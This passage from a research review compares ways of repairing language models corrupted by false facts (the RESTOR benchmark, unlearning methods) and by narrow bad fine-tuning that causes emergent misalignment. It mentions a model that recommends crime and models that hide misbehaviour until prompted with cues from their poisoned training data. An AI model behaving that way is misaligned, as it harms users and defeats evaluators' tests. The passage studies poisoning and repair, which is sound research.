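| True statements per false one (k) | Corrupted | Gradient ascent | KL | NPO |
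|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5 | 49.3 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| 1 | 50.7 | 42.2 | 45.2 | 64.9 |
| 3 | 50.4 | 34.9 | 47.5 | 64.0 |
| 5 | 44.5 | 38.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 |

Passages with only false facts did little harm. Adding true statements made the corruption more effective, probably because the passages became longer and more varied.

NPO brought accuracy back to between 62.8% and 64.9% in all six versions. When the passages contained some true statements, NPO closed 82% to 94% of the gap to the clean model. Gradient ascent left the model worse than it was after corruption, and KL mostly did not help.

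### False answers that disappear without the true ones returning

The methods look much more alike when judged only by whether the false answers are gone. For k = 4, Rezaei and colleagues tracked the questions that the clean model had answered correctly but the corrupted model had not, as well as those that both had answered correctly.

| Method | Wrong answer changed | True answer restored | Surviving true answers lost |
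|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 93.6% | 73.4% | 3.7% |
| KL | 89.0% | 39.2% | 26.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 87.6% | 21.3% | 32.1% |

The methods differ by 6 points on changed answers and by 52 points on restored ones. An evaluator who counted changed answers, as Goel and colleagues suggested for images without correct labels, would have judged all three methods successful.

One of their examples is Nelson Mandela. The clean model gave his occupation as politician and his birthplace as Mvezo, both correct. The corrupted model called him a musician but still had the right birthplace. After gradient ascent, it called him a writer and moved his birthplace to Johannesburg. (GPT-3.5 marked "writer" wrong although the accepted answers included "autobiographer". It was right in 94 of 100 cases that the researchers checked by hand, which is good enough for differences as large as these.)

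The probabilities the models gave to different answers are consistent with this. Gradient ascent and NPO both made the false answers less likely. NPO made the true answers likely again, whereas gradient ascent spread much of the probability over other plausible answers.

The loss functions suggest why. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a word in a false passage, divided by the probability that the corrupted model gave it. Gradient ascent pushes the log-probability of the word down with constant force. Differentiating the NPO loss gives a force of

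2r^β / (1 + r^β),

relative to its starting value, where β is a setting of the method. With β = 1, the force has dropped to 18% by the time the word is ten times less likely. NPO therefore largely stops once the false text has become improbable, while gradient ascent keeps changing the model and can damage what it still knows. Rezaei and colleagues attribute the different results to the loss functions but say that the specific causes need more analysis.

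Overall accuracy somewhat overstates how well NPO restores the lost answers. At k = 4, the repaired model's accuracy was only 2.4 points below the clean model's, but NPO had failed to restore 27% of the lost answers, which by itself should lower accuracy by at least 5 points. The repaired model must have made up the difference by correctly answering questions that the clean model had got wrong, perhaps partly by luck, since the models sample their answers.

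### When there is a true answer to go back to

RESTOR is an easier setting in one respect, because Llama-3 had learned the true facts before it was trained on the false ones. Most of the image classifiers were trained on clean and corrupted pictures together, so they had no such earlier knowledge to recover. Rezaei and colleagues also confined the corruption and the repair to the same small set of added parameters, which probably made the damage easier to reverse.

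Prior knowledge also mattered within the benchmark. NPO usually restored answers about citizenship and languages, which the clean model knew well. It mostly failed to restore answers about causes of death and awards, where the clean model had been less reliable. The model stopped giving the false answers to those questions too, but gave other wrong answers instead.

None of the methods could undo a messier kind of corruption. Rezaei and colleagues took about 3,000 Wikipedia passages and replaced common names with those of five of the people, so that the text attributed Beyoncé's recording career, for example, to the oceanographer Jacques Cousteau. Accuracy on questions about the five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%. After unlearning, it was between 28.4% and 32.4%, and with only five people, differences that small could easily be noise.

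NPO's lead also depends on the model and on how precisely developers can locate the falsehoods. When the forget set held only the false facts, without the true statements around them, KL rose from 42.0% to 57.7% at k = 4, while NPO fell slightly, from 63.4% to 60.5%. On another model, Mistral 7B, NPO closed only 44% of the gap, while KL closed 58% when its forget set held only the false facts.

Developers who have kept an earlier copy of the model can also use the method from *Revisiting the Past* (2025). It uses that copy to compute the direction in which the false documents push the parameters, then moves the corrupted model's parameters the opposite way. The method was competitive on RESTOR even with copies from much earlier in training. The paper's explanation is that misinformation changes the parameters in an unusually distinctive way.

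### Damage to people whom the passages never mentioned

The closest thing to a test set in RESTOR is a group of 25 people whom the false training passages never mention. Rezaei and colleagues trained the model on false facts about 25 other people, then tested it on all 50. Accuracy fell from 66.3% to 48.7% on the targeted people, a drop of 17.7 points, and from 65.0% to 50.3% on the untargeted people, a drop of 14.7 points. With roughly 500 questions per group, the 3-point difference between these drops may not mean much.

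The model seems to have learned something false about types of question, such as those about people's occupations, and not just about individuals. In the published examples, the corrupted model called both Mandela and the American politician Aaron Burr musicians. This corruption is clearly more regular than random label swaps, even though the researchers altered each fact separately.

In RESTOR, Rezaei and colleagues show that the damage spreads to untargeted people, but they do not report accuracy for those people after unlearning. A method that restored Mandela's occupation might also have repaired the answers about everyone else, just as breaking the link between white pixels and "airplane" corrects predictions on new images. Or it might have corrected only the facts in the forget set.

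### Whether silence about the training text is enough

Yoon and colleagues argue that tests based on the forget set cannot settle this kind of question. Their position paper uses "derived capability" to mean a behaviour that a model learns from some training data and applies beyond it. Poisoning is one of their main examples. An attacker wants the model to misbehave later, perhaps when a trigger appears, whether or not it can recite the poisoned text. A model that no longer reproduces the text may still misbehave. The paper recommends that evaluators measure the induced behaviour directly, compare the model with one that never saw the data, and check whether a little harmless fine-tuning brings the behaviour back.

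They also set out several objections, the most serious of which for repair is that a retrained model may be the wrong standard. A retrained model can make up answers where it lacks evidence, but the owner of a corrupted model wants true answers. Yoon and colleagues reply that seeking true answers is a legitimate aim, but that it differs from unlearning and should have a different name.

The objection is right that a retrained model is a poor standard, as it also was for images when developers had missed some of the corruption. But that doesn't justify testing on the training text. If the goal is true answers to new questions, there is even more reason to test with new questions. A clean reference model still shows what score to expect. Without one, an accuracy of 64% on RESTOR would look like a failed repair.

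Suppression is easier to justify when the text itself is dangerous. If a model has learned private addresses, its owner may be satisfied once nobody can extract them. Giving no answer would also be better than confidently giving a false one. On RESTOR, however, gradient ascent replaced about two thirds of the lost answers with new wrong ones.

Yoon and colleagues rely on experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues for evidence that unlearning often leaves poisoned behaviour in place. Those results were more mixed than the paper's title suggests, but a test that never elicits a behaviour still cannot show that the behaviour is gone.

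### Narrow bad data and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may recommend crime to a user who needs money. Several groups have reversed the effect with good examples, but few measured recovery both on prompts like the training data and on unrelated ones.

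In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) measured both a model's answers to general prompts and its tendency to write insecure code. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to repair it by training it further on either secure code or correct health advice. On 44 general prompts, both repairs worked within 35 training steps of four examples each. Malicious answers fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. But by the end of the repair, the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice.

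Training on health advice thus repaired the broad behaviour better than the narrow one. Similarly, with continued training on cats and dogs, answers on new pictures recovered faster than answers on the swapped pictures. The resemblance is loose, because general questions differ from coding requests much more than new pictures of cats differ from old ones.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured the two sides in separate experiments. They trained models on harmful answers from one of twelve combinations of topic and task, such as medical advice or critiques of financial plans. Fine-tuning these models on good answers from almost any combination, even one with a different topic and task, brought the rate of harmful answers on 240 broad prompts close to zero.

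In the other experiment, the damaged model learned to imitate the undamaged model's word probabilities on those broad prompts. Askin and colleagues then tested it on medical and financial prompts, including the kind that had done the damage. Harmful answers fell from 75.3% to 0.4% for a Llama model and from 70.1% to 0.6% for a Qwen model. Training the models to imitate their undamaged versions on 800 of the original harmful examples worked almost as well, leaving 3.3% and 0.4% of answers harmful. Developers who still have the undamaged model could go back to it, so the experiment is more useful for understanding the damage than for repairing it. The medical and financial test prompts were also new, so even these figures do not strictly measure recovery on the training set.

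Most of these scores measure suppression. Askin and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if another model rates it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. An answer whose alignment rating rises from 20 to 40 is therefore no longer counted, even though it is still not good. As with attack success rates, the rate can fall to zero even if the model has not fully healed. A single rate can also hide differences between kinds of misbehaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tracked eight kinds in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) and found that models with similar overall rates could differ a lot in which ones they showed. When Wang and colleagues tested a broader set of behaviours, all of them decreased during repair, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps.

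The speed of recovery is also in doubt. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after just 40 examples, and later resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They tested the model on only eight general questions, so its tendency to give risky financial advice could have changed differently.

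A clean result on general questions can also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined models trained on mixtures of bad and benign data, and models trained on insecure code and then on benign data. Some behaved well in the usual tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from the bad training data. For these models, as with backdoored image classifiers, prompts that resemble the training data are the more sensitive test.

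### How far the comparison with images goes

Solid data in both fields support the distinction between forgetting and healing. In both, some methods remove most of the wrong answers without restoring the right ones, and some corruptions worsen the model's performance on inputs it never trained on.

There is also some evidence that narrow and broad misbehaviour share a cause, comparable to the learned link behind a trigger. Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's internal activity into separate features and found one, associated with toxic characters, that became more active in all their broadly misaligned models. Suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, brought open models' rates of misalignment close to their original levels by adjusting single features. However, a shared cause would not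 by itself explain why health advice left more of the insecure coding in place than secure code did.

The amount of bad data needed to change a model's behaviour varies greatly. Corrupting 0.2% of the training images was enough to plant a trigger. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment only when 25% of the fine-tuning examples were bad health advice, or 75% were insecure code. At 5%, the toxic feature was already more active, but behavioural tests still found no misalignment. A model could therefore pass a behavioural test after it has begun to change internally.

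Regularity and the discovery rate still apply to text only by analogy. The three-way image experiment varied both, but Schoepf and colleagues point out that RESTOR does not separate its tasks by either. Every repair in RESTOR's main experiments was given the complete set of false facts, and nobody computed a consistency score for those facts. RESTOR's two groups of people would make a direct test fairly easy. An experimenter could corrupt facts about 25 people, give the unlearning method only some of the false passages, and question the repaired model about all 50 people.
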